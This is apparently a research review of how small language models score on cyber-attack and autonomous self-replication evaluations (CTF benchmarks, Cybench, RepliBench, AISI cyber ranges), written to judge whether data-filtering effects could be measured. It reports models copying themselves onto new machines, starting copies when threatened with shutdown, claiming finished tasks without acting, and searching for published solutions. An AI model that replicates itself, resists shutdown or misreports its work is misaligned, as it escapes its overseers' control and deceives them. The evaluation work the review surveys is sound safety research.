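In mid-2025 Peters, a software engineer working at his own expense, applied METR's method to attacks on computer systems. He combined five benchmarks containing 552 tasks in total. The 362 tasks in two of the benchmarks each require a single terminal command or part of one, and take people between 1 second and 4 minutes. The other three benchmarks contain 190 capture-the-flag challenges that take from about 10 seconds to 25 hours. These include the challenges from Cybench, a benchmark built from professional competitions.

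This covers the range between 15 seconds and 4 minutes far better than METR's tasks do. The best models Peters tested had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every five months.

His two oldest models, GPT-2 and a version of GPT-3, only continue text, so for the terminal commands he gave them worked examples to imitate. He did not run them on the capture-the-flag challenges and assigned them zero on all 190, which he considered fair. About a third of the data for each model is therefore assumed, including the scores on some challenges that would take a person well under a minute. He observed these two models only on single commands, so their cyber horizons provide no evidence about whether a weak model can carry out even a short attack.

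Peters also found that o4-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, did slightly better than the company's larger o3. He checked the grading, found no obvious faults, and concluded that the result was probably due to chance. Each model had tried each task only once, and few of the tasks were long. Noise of that size could easily hide a real but modest effect of filtering in a comparison between a baseline model and a filtered one.

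Old competition challenges have another weakness as a test of filtering. Peters is nearly certain that many of them were in the models' training data, and he caught models searching the web for published solutions several times before he restricted their access. A filter that removes text about hacking would probably also remove those solutions. The filtered model would then score lower partly because it had not seen the answers to these challenges, and its skill on new ones might have changed much less.

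In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) lists the single attempts and the quality of the human times among the limitations of the earlier study, and announces an extension. He had estimated most of the times with the help of an AI model. For Cybench, he used the time the first team took to solve each challenge in competition, which is probably much shorter than an ordinary professional would need.

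The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a newer study in which the AI safety firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that the cyber horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Two leading models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours when allowed two million tokens per task.

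Three hours is 30 times the 6 minutes that Peters reported. The best models in the two studies came out only eight to ten months apart. At a doubling time of five or six months, the horizon should have grown about three- or fourfold, so most of the difference must come from how the studies measured it. For instance, Peters limited agents to 15 or 25 tool calls per challenge, and a tighter limit lowers scores most on long tasks. A small model's horizon from one study therefore shouldn't be compared with a large model's horizon from another.

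The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses another standard, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It estimates this length at 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If METR's fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% lengths also held for cyber tasks, the 50% length would be about 80 minutes. AISI says its token limit causes it to underestimate what leading models can do.

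The Lyptus trend since 2019 has the same weakness as METR's. Its earliest models could do almost none of the longer tasks, so their horizons have to be estimated from very short tasks and from scores of zero, whether measured or assumed.

### Current small models with tools

Giving current small models tools and gradually harder tasks shows more directly what they can do. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, along with GPT-5, over 16,542 runs. Its 30 tasks are split evenly into six tiers. The lowest tier needs no tools. The next four require the agent, in order, to call one tool, chain two tools, make a choice that depends on an earlier result, and combine several sources that may conflict. In the highest tier, the agent has to plan over 8 to 12 tool calls while keeping to a set of constraints.

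All tasks use the same eight simple tools, for actions such as looking up or comparing records, on a small made-up database. A run passes only if the agent gives the right answer, uses the required tools in order and avoids certain errors, such as inventing a tool. The table gives the share of runs passed by the models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and by some larger ones for comparison.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | One tool | Two-tool chain | Choice | Several sources | Planning |
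|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 69% | 40% | 9% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 | 68% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Granite 4 | 3 | 80% | 56% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 88% | 56% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 96% | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | 76% | 72% | 20% | 36% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 | 8 | 84% | 84% | 56% | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 76% | 64% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
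| Gemma 4 | 26 | 96% | 72% | 59% | 32% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 96% | 72% | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | not public | 98% | 82% | 51% | 42% | 10% |

Small models score well above zero on the easier tiers. If a filter affected their ability to use two tools in sequence, most of them score high enough for the effect to be easily detectable. On the planning tier, however, 11 of the 16 open-weight models scored zero.

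Here too, parameter count explains little of the difference in scores. An 8-billion-parameter model got the best planning score, while models with 24, 26 and 32 billion parameters scored zero. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral did worse than its 8-billion-parameter sibling on every tier, by 60 points on single tool use. Each tier has only five tasks, so a quirk in one task can change a score substantially, and even GPT-5 scores near zero on the planning tier. Karmakar and Chatterjee didn't time people on the tasks either, so the scores can't be converted to time horizons.

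The published uncertainty for the zeros is also misleading. Each open-weight model had 125 runs on the planning tier, and the reported 95% interval for a zero score is 0% to 0%. The researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the observed runs, so when every run failed, every sample contained only failures. The zeros show only that success is rare, since a model that succeeded in 2% of runs, each independent of the others, would still fail all 125 about 8% of the time.

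A model can also score zero for a trivial reason. On one planning task, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral carried out the right steps but wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of using the required submission tool, and it failed all five runs. When Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction to use the tool, it passed all five. The instruction didn't help the four other models they tried, which failed earlier in the task. For example, the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 ran out of steps in 41% of planning runs and called nonexistent tools in another 36%.

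These results are also an optimistic guide to how academic models would perform. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested only models that could already call tools through a built-in format, and excluded any that wrote their tool calls as plain text. The 6.9-billion-parameter base models from the filtering studies have not been trained to call tools, so they would probably have been excluded. Even a version tuned to do so would start from a much weaker model than the commercial ones in the table.

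Specialised training can take a small model much further. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to operate a web browser from screenshots. All three were given the same training data, most of it recordings of an agent based on the much larger GPT-5.4, so they allow an unusually clean comparison of model sizes.

| Test | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion | GPT-5.4 agent |
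|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, whole task | 80.8% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web, whole task | 57.3% | 63.4% | 72.3% | 83.4% |
| WebTailBench, whole task | 27.4% | 32.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% |
| WebTailBench, intermediate steps | 60.3% | 64.5% | 72.9% | 79.6% |

Even the 4-billion-parameter model scores far above zero on all of these tests. It also beats the group's previous model, Fara-7B, by 23 points on Online-Mind2Web with little more than half the parameters, so training evidently mattered more than size. The model falls further behind the agent it learned from on harder tests. It reaches 87% of that agent's score on WebVoyager but 48% on WebTailBench when only whole tasks count, or 76% with credit for intermediate steps.

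Awadallah and colleagues also found that success fell as runs took more steps, for models of every size and more sharply on the harder tests. This does not by itself show that small models fail because tasks are long, since a lost agent keeps clicking and so makes its run longer. The larger models also tended to finish in fewer steps. The length of a run therefore reflects both the difficulty of the task and the skill of the model. To compare how task length affects a baseline model and a filtered one, researchers should measure each task's length beforehand, by timing people or counting the steps in a known solution, rather than sort runs by how long each agent took.

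## Placing small models on autonomous replication tasks

Most of METR's tasks are ordinary software work. Autonomous replication is closer to the danger itself. An agent that replicates autonomously obtains money or computing power, sets up working copies of a model on other machines and keeps them running without human help, so switching off one machine would not stop it. Evaluators have tested for this ability since 2023, but mostly in the strongest models. There is little evidence on small models, and it comes from simplified versions of the task.

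### Why evaluators test the parts separately

An agent has to get through several quite different stages to replicate, and if it fails at any one of them, no new copy runs. Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be its chances of passing each stage once it has passed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing the whole chain is

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

which can't be higher than the smallest of them. Suppose an agent passes three stages 90%, 80% and 70% of the time but passes the fourth only 1% of the time. It then replicates in 0.5% of attempts. A filter that halved its success at the first stage would lower this to 0.25%, and no affordable experiment would detect the change. Twenty attempts per model at the first stage alone would usually be enough to show a fall from 90% to 45%.

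A score of zero on one stage is less reassuring if someone else can complete that stage for the agent. METR's first study of autonomous replication therefore did not count stealing the model's own weights as part of the ability, because the weights might already have leaked.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) defined autonomous replication and adaptation as an agent's ability to make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change approach when a strategy fails. They built four agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and ran each agent once on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. Harder ones included installing a 6-billion-parameter model on a rented server and retraining a 7-billion-parameter model to handle longer texts. When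 an agent refused a task, a person edited the refusal so that the run could continue, because the researchers wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often proposed plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they consistently failed to overcome difficulties. In one long run, an agent researched a different person with the same name as its target and used that research in later steps.

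Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate, but they declined to extend that conclusion to the next generation of models, trained with about 100 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). They thought that good assurance that those models could not replicate would require further tests during pretraining. They also expected that further training of the existing models could produce much more competent agents.

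### RepliBench and the rise in component scores

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, is the most systematic attempt to test the components. It covers four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, setting the model up on new machines, obtaining the money or computing power to run it, and keeping access to those machines. The institute divided these into 20 task families, most with easier and harder variants. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. All the tests ran in closed environments, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where possible.

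The institute ran seven frontier models. The best, which a later study identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest variants alone, it exceeded 50% in 9 of the 20 families. The announcement names no small model, and the seven are unlikely to include one, since the institute describes them as frontier models.

A pass@10 above 50% is a generous standard, because an agent reaches it on a task if about 7% of its attempts succeed. If replication had four independent stages and an agent had a 7% chance at each, it would complete all four about once in 42,000 attempts. The AI Security Institute therefore concludes that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them all may still fail to. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score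 would not show that a model would try to replicate of its own accord.

Some failures also had little to do with ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task when they had taken no action, stopped early despite instructions, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated. If a data intervention changed how often a model did these things, its RepliBench score would change even if its skills stayed the same.

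Scores on the components have risen quickly. AISI found that, on 11 of the 20 families, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, but still struggled to set up copies and keep access to them. Small academic models are much weaker than the best model of early 2023, so they would probably score close to zero on most of these families. But no published RepliBench result for such a model confirms this.

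### The 2026 study, and what size does not tell

RepliBench never tests the stages as one continuous run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the chain in one run. In a closed test network, an agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install a working copy of a model there. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The targets were easy, each with a single weakness and no further defences, and the agents did not have to earn money or avoid being noticed.

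The table gives the share of runs that ended in a working copy, excluding runs in which the model refused. In the Qwen names, the first number is the parameter count in billions, and a number after "A" is how many billion parameters are active for each token.

| Model acting as agent | Weights it had to copy | Runs without refusal | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 33% |
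| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0% |

The closed models copied another model's weights because outsiders use closed models through the developers' servers, which give an agent no access to the weights. Air and colleagues stored the Qwen weights on the agent's starting machine. Opus 4.6's 81% therefore measures skill at breaking in and installing a model, and does not show that Opus 4.6 could copy itself out of Anthropic's systems.

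The smallest model in the table beat a model with more than four times as many parameters. It also beat GPT-5, which has a time horizon of over two hours on METR's tasks. Someone choosing models for a replication test by size or general reputation would have expected a different order.

The 27-billion-parameter model's lead over the 122-billion-parameter model, 33% against 19%, could be luck. With 48 and 47 runs, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in about one comparison in nine. The 27-billion model also presumably uses more parameters for each token, all 27 billion against about 10 billion for the 122-billion model, and it comes from a later Qwen generation.

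The difference between GPT-5 and the open-weight agents is statistically clear, but the test conditions differed. GPT-5 had to install a 122-billion-parameter model and did the whole job in one session. The open-weight agents could hand the installation to a second agent with an empty context window, which kept them from running out of context. The set-up may therefore account for part of GPT-5's disadvantage.

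The two models with 35 billion parameters allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of active parameters and used the same scaffold. The older one gained full control of the target machine in 36% of runs and the newer one in 81%. That gap is too large to be chance, and it must come from training, since the sizes are equal. Here too, parameter count predicts a baseline model's score poorly.

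These intermediate results also show that replication depends on every step in the chain. The newer 35-billion-parameter model broke in more often than the 27-billion-parameter one (81% against 58%) but produced fewer working copies, because it failed more often at installation. A test that scored only the break-in would have ranked the two models in the opposite order. Breaking in is one component of replication, and measuring small models' skill at it belongs in tests of cyber ability.

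### What is known below 10 billion parameters

Air and colleagues tested no model smaller than 27 billion parameters, and METR's 2023 study tested only GPT-4 and Claude. Small models' results in both should therefore be recorded as "not tested" rather than zero. Three other studies included small models, but each made the task easier in some way.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave each agent permission to use a second machine and told it to set up a running copy of itself there. The agent had to log in, transfer the files, install missing software and start both the model and its scaffold. They tested 32 open-weight models ten times each, and 11 models succeeded at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters.

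Thirteen of the 32 models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so each of the 13 must have failed all ten of its attempts. Ten failures are weak evidence about a single model, since one that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. But the 130 failures together make it unlikely that these models succeed more than 2% or 3% of the time on average.

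Short time limits and context windows may have made the test harder for the small models. Models with up to 30 billion parameters got 40 minutes, while larger ones got two hours. The researchers based these limits mainly on file transfer times, but a small model that makes many mistakes also needs time to correct them. Four of the 13 could process no more than about 8,000 tokens at once, and the scaffold dropped the oldest parts of the record when it became too long.

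Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on the whole task but still completed some of its parts. Pan and colleagues also counted the parts each agent completed, and Llama 3.1 8B completed about a fifth as many as Llama 3.3 70B, which did copy itself. Grading the parts can therefore reveal partial ability in a model that never completes the whole task.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores for one small model, on a much easier task. The agents ran as a service on a cluster of machines that they already controlled, where a single command could start another copy. In one setting the service was overloaded, and in the other an automated process kept shutting copies down. The researchers instructed the agent to keep the service healthy or available and never mentioned replication.

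| Test | Small models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: copy itself to a second machine | 13 models, 1.7 to 9.2 billion | No successes, ten attempts each |
| Zhang and colleagues: overloaded service | Qwen3-8B | Started a copy in 80% to 90% of attempts |
| | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues: threatened shutdown | Qwen3-8B | Started a copy in 60% of attempts |
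| | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% |

The scores in the last four rows mix capability with inclination, so a zero does not necessarily show that a model cannot replicate. Llama 3.3 70B also scored 0% in the overloaded setting, although it had copied itself when Pan and colleagues told it to. It may not have identified replication as a solution, or it may have been disinclined to try it. The same could be true of the small models.

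High scores at starting a copy also didn't carry over to the harder part of the shutdown test, in which the agent had to set up a separate service that the shutdowns would not reach. Qwen3-8B and several much larger models never managed this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the same 0%, 40% and 100% for the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, but it is an earlier report from the same laboratory, so its agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

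The third study, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), used a harmless related task. Hintze asked models to write a program that trains a tiny new model to reproduce the program's own text, so that the tiny model could in turn produce another. The models got an error report after each failure and up to five tries per conversation. Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B succeeded, but no model with 8 billion parameters or fewer did in any of its ten conversations. Hintze ran those small models in a compressed form, which can reduce ability. The task also needs no network access or computer administration, so it tests programming more than what evaluators usually mean by replication.

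All the small models in these studies are commercial or institutional releases that had much more training than the academic models in the filtering experiments. An academic baseline would very probably score zero on Pan and colleagues' full task, and nobody has reported whether it could complete any part of it.

Even if the baseline model scored above the floor, a filter might not change its score on a whole replication task. The obstacles that Pan and colleagues recorded were mostly ordinary problems of computer administration: unsuitable commands, missing software, and commands used wrongly. A filter aimed at dangerous subjects would leave most text about such work in the training data. It might reduce the model's skill at breaking into machines, or its inclination to replicate, without affecting its ability to install software. Researchers therefore need to decide which stage of the task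 the filter should affect before they choose a replication test.

### Small weights are easier to copy

Small models are worse at copying themselves, although their size makes the copying easier. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and a 122-billion-parameter model takes up 244. The smaller model transfers faster and runs on cheaper, more widely available machines. Air and colleagues needed two high-end processors to run their largest Qwen model and one for each of the others. Hintze argues that the size of current large models would make their covert spread easy to detect, an obstacle that a small model would largely avoid.

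When each agent has to copy itself, a larger agent may be more skilled and still fail because it has more data to copy in the time allowed. This can distort comparisons across model sizes, but not between a baseline model and a filtered model of the same size. Evaluators can avoid the distortion by giving every agent the same model to install, as Kinniment and colleagues did with a 6-billion-parameter model.

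Such a test also covers a danger that self-copying tests miss. A capable agent could install a small model that could not replicate by itself, and filtering the small model's training data would not reduce the capable agent's skill.

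## Placing small models on multi-step cyber tasks

Breaking into a machine is one stage of replication, and evaluators can test it at many levels of difficulty, from tasks that take a single command to tasks that take dozens of linked steps across a simulated company network. Small models do fairly well at some levels and score near zero at others. A cyber time horizon combines these results into one number, so researchers need to examine the tests separately to find a level where a filter's effect could show.

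### What each test grades

At the lowest level, the model only has to write a command. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) gave models 5,000 plain-English requests, each calling for one command to one of 1,642 security tools. A program compares the model's command with a reference command, without running either. It gives partial scores for choosing the right tool and for filling in the options, and an exact score only if the whole command matches.

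A model can therefore get an exact-match score of zero for misspelling one option or writing a different command that would also have worked. Large models often fail too. Li and colleagues tested 24 set-ups of open-weight models with 8 to 753 billion parameters, and none got more than 42% of commands exactly right from the request alone. They got the options wrong more often than the tool. Partial scores are more useful for comparing two weak models because they can differ even when neither model gets a whole command right.

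The researchers also ran the test with the tools' manuals in the prompt. A filtering experiment could use this version, like O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test, to separate knowledge of the tools from the ability to use them. As with METR's one-step tasks, though, a good score is weak evidence that a model could carry out an attack.

Capture-the-flag puzzles require several steps. Three public sets cover different levels. InterCode-CTF has 100 puzzles from a site for high-school students, NYU CTF Bench has 200 from a university-level competition, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions. An agent usually scores one for finding the hidden text, or flag, and zero otherwise, however close it came.

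Agents can get that zero in different ways. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) introduced the university-level set and tested two open-weight models on it, Mixtral and LLaMA. Neither solved any challenges, and all of their failures were wrong answers. GPT-3.5 and Claude solved a few challenges and gave up in about half of their failed attempts.

The hardest multi-step cyber tasks are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to get from machine to machine. Evaluators usually count the steps the agent completes, so a score of zero means it failed at the first step.

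### Small models on the puzzles

The most useful results for small models come from *Cyber-Zero* (2025), which tested several on all three sets of puzzles. Each agent had one attempt per puzzle and up to 40 turns. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures for the ordinary Qwen models and adds commercial models for comparison. The two papers share a lead author, so the second isn't independent confirmation. Both papers excluded 17 puzzles that couldn't be set up, which left 91, 192 and 40 puzzles in the three sets.

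| Model | Parameters (billions) | High school (InterCode-CTF) | University (NYU CTF) | Professional (Cybench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 34.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not public | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% |

The two ordinary small models score well above zero on the high-school puzzles. Qwen3-8B solved 38 of 91, about the same share as GPT-4 when the set was new. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100. Qwen3-8B isn't necessarily as skilled as GPT-4 was, because the scaffolds were different and published solutions have had longer to get into training data. But a filter that halved Qwen3-8B's score would cause a visible drop, from 38 puzzles to 19.

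Qwen3-8B solved few of the puzzles in the other two columns, only 3 of the 192 university puzzles and 2 of the 40 professional ones. *Cyber-Zero* describes performance as rising predictably with model size. This holds on the high-school puzzles but not on Cybench, where the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models got the same score and the 14-billion model beat both. Since Cybench did not detect a fourfold difference in size, it is unlikely to detect the effect of filtering the pretraining data.

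SWE-agent-LM's zeros seem to have a different cause. The model is a version of Qwen2.5 trained to fix software, and *Cyber-Zero* reports that its runs showed it failing to follow basic instructions. After the researchers trained it on 9,464 simulated records of agents solving puzzles, its high-school score rose from 0% to 46.2%. The same training raised the ordinary Qwen2.5 model's score from 34.1% to 47.3%. The two models finished almost level, which suggests that SWE-agent-LM's initial zero mostly reflected a problem with following instructions. Post-training alone can evidently reduce a model's score to zero, which in a filtering experiment would hide any effect of the filter.

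Nordio and Lotto (2026) independently tested smaller models in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*. They ran two versions of Google's Gemma 4, E2B and E4B, on a modified version of the high-school set. Both models were compressed to fit into less than 6 gigabytes of memory. E2B solved 14% of the puzzles in a single attempt, and E4B solved 23% in one set of runs and 25% in another.

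With five attempts per puzzle, E2B solved 25% and E4B solved 41%. If the puzzles had all been equally hard, the models would have solved about 53% and 76%, so the successes were concentrated on the easier puzzles, as in Qin and colleagues' repeated runs. A scaffold that kept the overall plan separate from the details of each attempt raised E4B's score to 39%, but E2B's only to 19%.

These scores may understate what the two models can do, because the agents were allowed to give up, and Nordio and Lotto suspect that this option made them stop too early. But the scores are probably too high to represent small models in general, because these were the only two models the researchers found within their memory limit that could complete the benchmark reliably.

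### A flag without an attack

Scores above zero need checking too, because an agent can get a flag without breaking into anything, for example by finding it in an exposed file or remembering it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six leading models on 240 puzzles. Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of the flags came with evidence of a real exploit. Two AI models made these judgements, and security researchers who rechecked a sample mostly agreed with them.

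For the high-school set, where small models do best, the typical share of flags found through attacks was 64%. Milner and colleagues tested no small models, but if the same share applied to Qwen3-8B's 41.8% score, about 27 points would come from attacks and 15 from flags that the agent found some other way. A filter on hacking text would not stop an agent from reading an exposed file, so even a perfect filter might leave those 15 points in place. In that case, researchers should compare scores with 15% instead of zero, just as they would compare scores on four-option questions with the 25% expected from guessing.

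Outright recall of flags seems rare; Milner and colleagues traced only nine to the model's memory. Published solutions in the training data are still a concern, because a model that remembers how someone solved a puzzle can repeat the method and leave a record that looks like a real attack. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved 14.4% of the university set but only 6.3% of live competition challenges, though the live challenges may also have been harder.

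### Cybench: whole challenges and subtasks

Developers use Cybench widely, and it offers a way to give partial credit. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) includes challenges that took the fastest human team anywhere from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours to solve. Working without guidance, none of the eight models tested solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

Leading models have since scored close to the maximum. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured 94.1% for GPT-5.5 and 86.4% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, averaged over three attempts at each of 39 challenges. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 0% in the same study because it refused all 117 attempts before taking any action. The study sensibly reported refusals next to the scores, since refusals can also leave a small commercial model near zero.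 A base model with no refusal training shouldn't have this problem.

For open models in between, scores stayed fairly low until recently. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four models solved 17% to 27% of 40 challenges, with ten attempts allowed at each. Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. These models are much larger than those in filtering studies, and they would presumably have solved fewer challenges with only one attempt.

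Zhang, Perry and colleagues expected many challenges to be beyond the models of the time, so they also divided each one into subtasks. These are questions with definite answers that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. The agent gets a few steps and one answer for each question, then goes on to the next, and the last question asks for the flag. This allows three scores:

| Score | Does the agent get the intermediate questions? | What counts |
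|---|---|---|
| Unguided | No | Whether it finds the flag |
| Subtask-guided | Yes | Whether it finds the flag at the end |
| Subtask | Yes | The share of questions it answers correctly |

In one example, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, so its subtask score was 0.8. Its subtask-guided score was 1 because it answered the last question correctly.

The subtask score is much less likely to be stuck at zero, but it depends less on planning because the questions specify what to look for and in what order. If a filter damaged only the model's ability to plan an attack, the subtask score might barely change. The score could also fall without any loss of planning ability if the filter removed facts about common flaws. An agent may also guess some answers, since a challenge might contain only a handful of files.

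*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports several small models' scores on the 171 subtasks in 40 challenges. Each model had one attempt per subtask, with at most five steps and no extended thinking (the long reasoning some models write before answering). After each subtask, the scaffold revealed the right answer.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Subtasks answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kolibri-1 | 78 (3.5 active) | 5.3% |
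| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 (4.5 effective) | 12.7% |
| alias3-micro, a specialised Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not public | 29.2% |

Alias Robotics, the security company that developed the specialised model, ran these tests itself and has an interest in a favourable comparison. Mayoral-Vilches reports outside confirmation of the 21.1%, but the other scores come from the company's own runs. Gemma's 12.7% in the table does not correspond to a whole number of subtasks out of 171, so it must come from a different total or an average over several runs.

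Kolibri-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its score was low partly because of the scaffold's answer parser, the code that picks the agent's answer out of its text. The standard parser accepted the first text that looked like an answer, even when the model was only describing what it planned to do. In 27 subtasks, this ended the attempt before the agent had run any commands. On the same transcripts, the model got 4 subtasks right with the standard parser and 9 with a rule that looked for the answer on the last line. The score was also low because the model ran out of steps without answering in 117 subtasks and often repeated its previous command.

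A change in parsing more than doubled one model's score. A filter, or the post-training that follows it, could easily change how a model phrases its reasoning, and with a parser like this, that could change its score even if its skill stayed the same. Anyone comparing a baseline model with a filtered one should therefore read a sample of transcripts from both before attributing a difference in scores to the filter.

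Opus 5.5's score of 29.2% is surprisingly low for one of the strongest models available, which suggests that the five-step limit, the parser or refusals held it down. The table is therefore poor evidence that a specialised 4-billion-parameter model comes anywhere near Opus 5.5 in real hacking skill. It does show that an ordinary small model can get some subtasks right. Qwen3.5-4B got 13, though some of those may have been lucky guesses. A filter could therefore remove at most 13 correct answers.

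### Simulated networks

AISI has built two ranges for testing longer attacks. In the first, called The Last Ones, an agent starts with access to a company's network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. The second, called Cooling Tower, is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither has active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alerts.

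AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 of the 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

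The agents completed more steps when they could use more inference compute. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. A step count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the token limit.

Later models finished both ranges. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10. AISI now estimates that the company network would take a human expert about 20 hours.

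AISI does not name any small models among those it has run on the ranges. Its follow-up, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both very large. GLM-5.2 got to about step 11 of the company network before it stalled. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to testing small models, since AISI says a full 100-million-token run of DeepSeek V4-Pro costs about $1.19.

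Counting steps only partly solves the floor problem. An agent gets credit long before it finishes, so even a fairly weak one can score something (GPT-4o averaged 1.7). But the steps come in a fixed order, so an agent that stalls at step 2 never attempts the other 30. If a filter removed knowledge that matters only at step 15, the baseline model and the filtered model would both stall at step 2 and get the same score.

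According to AISI, the record of a model's progress can't show whether it stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The difference matters when testing a filter on hacking text, which should affect hacking skill much more than planning. Researchers could find out more by starting agents at later points in the attack, so that failing one step doesn't hide their skill at later ones.

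A coarser score would push small models back toward zero. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into 9 milestones and gives credit for each milestone the agent reaches. A milestone covers between three and four steps on average, so an agent that usually completes one or two steps could score zero. AISI found that the most recent frontier models gained the most from extra tokens, so a small model may not gain much from them.

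### Which scores are really at zero

Recent commercial small models score clearly above the floor on the high-school puzzles, solving 14% to 42% in a single attempt. A large effect from a filter could show up there, provided that researchers check how the agents found their flags. University-level puzzles and whole Cybench challenges are effectively at the floor. Scores there range from 0% to 5% and rest on at most four solved puzzles per model, too few for a filter to visibly reduce. Scores on Cybench subtasks are slightly above the floor, and specialised training raises them further. Small models should be recorded as untested on AISI's ranges.

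However, even a commercial model may not get a usable score. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on code-breaking puzzles, with eight attempts at each. It solved between 2% and 14%, depending on whether it had hints and tools. Only about 40% of its answers were in the required format before further training, and that share doubled within the first 50 training steps. An older commercial model may therefore score near zero on a single category of puzzle, partly because of formatting.

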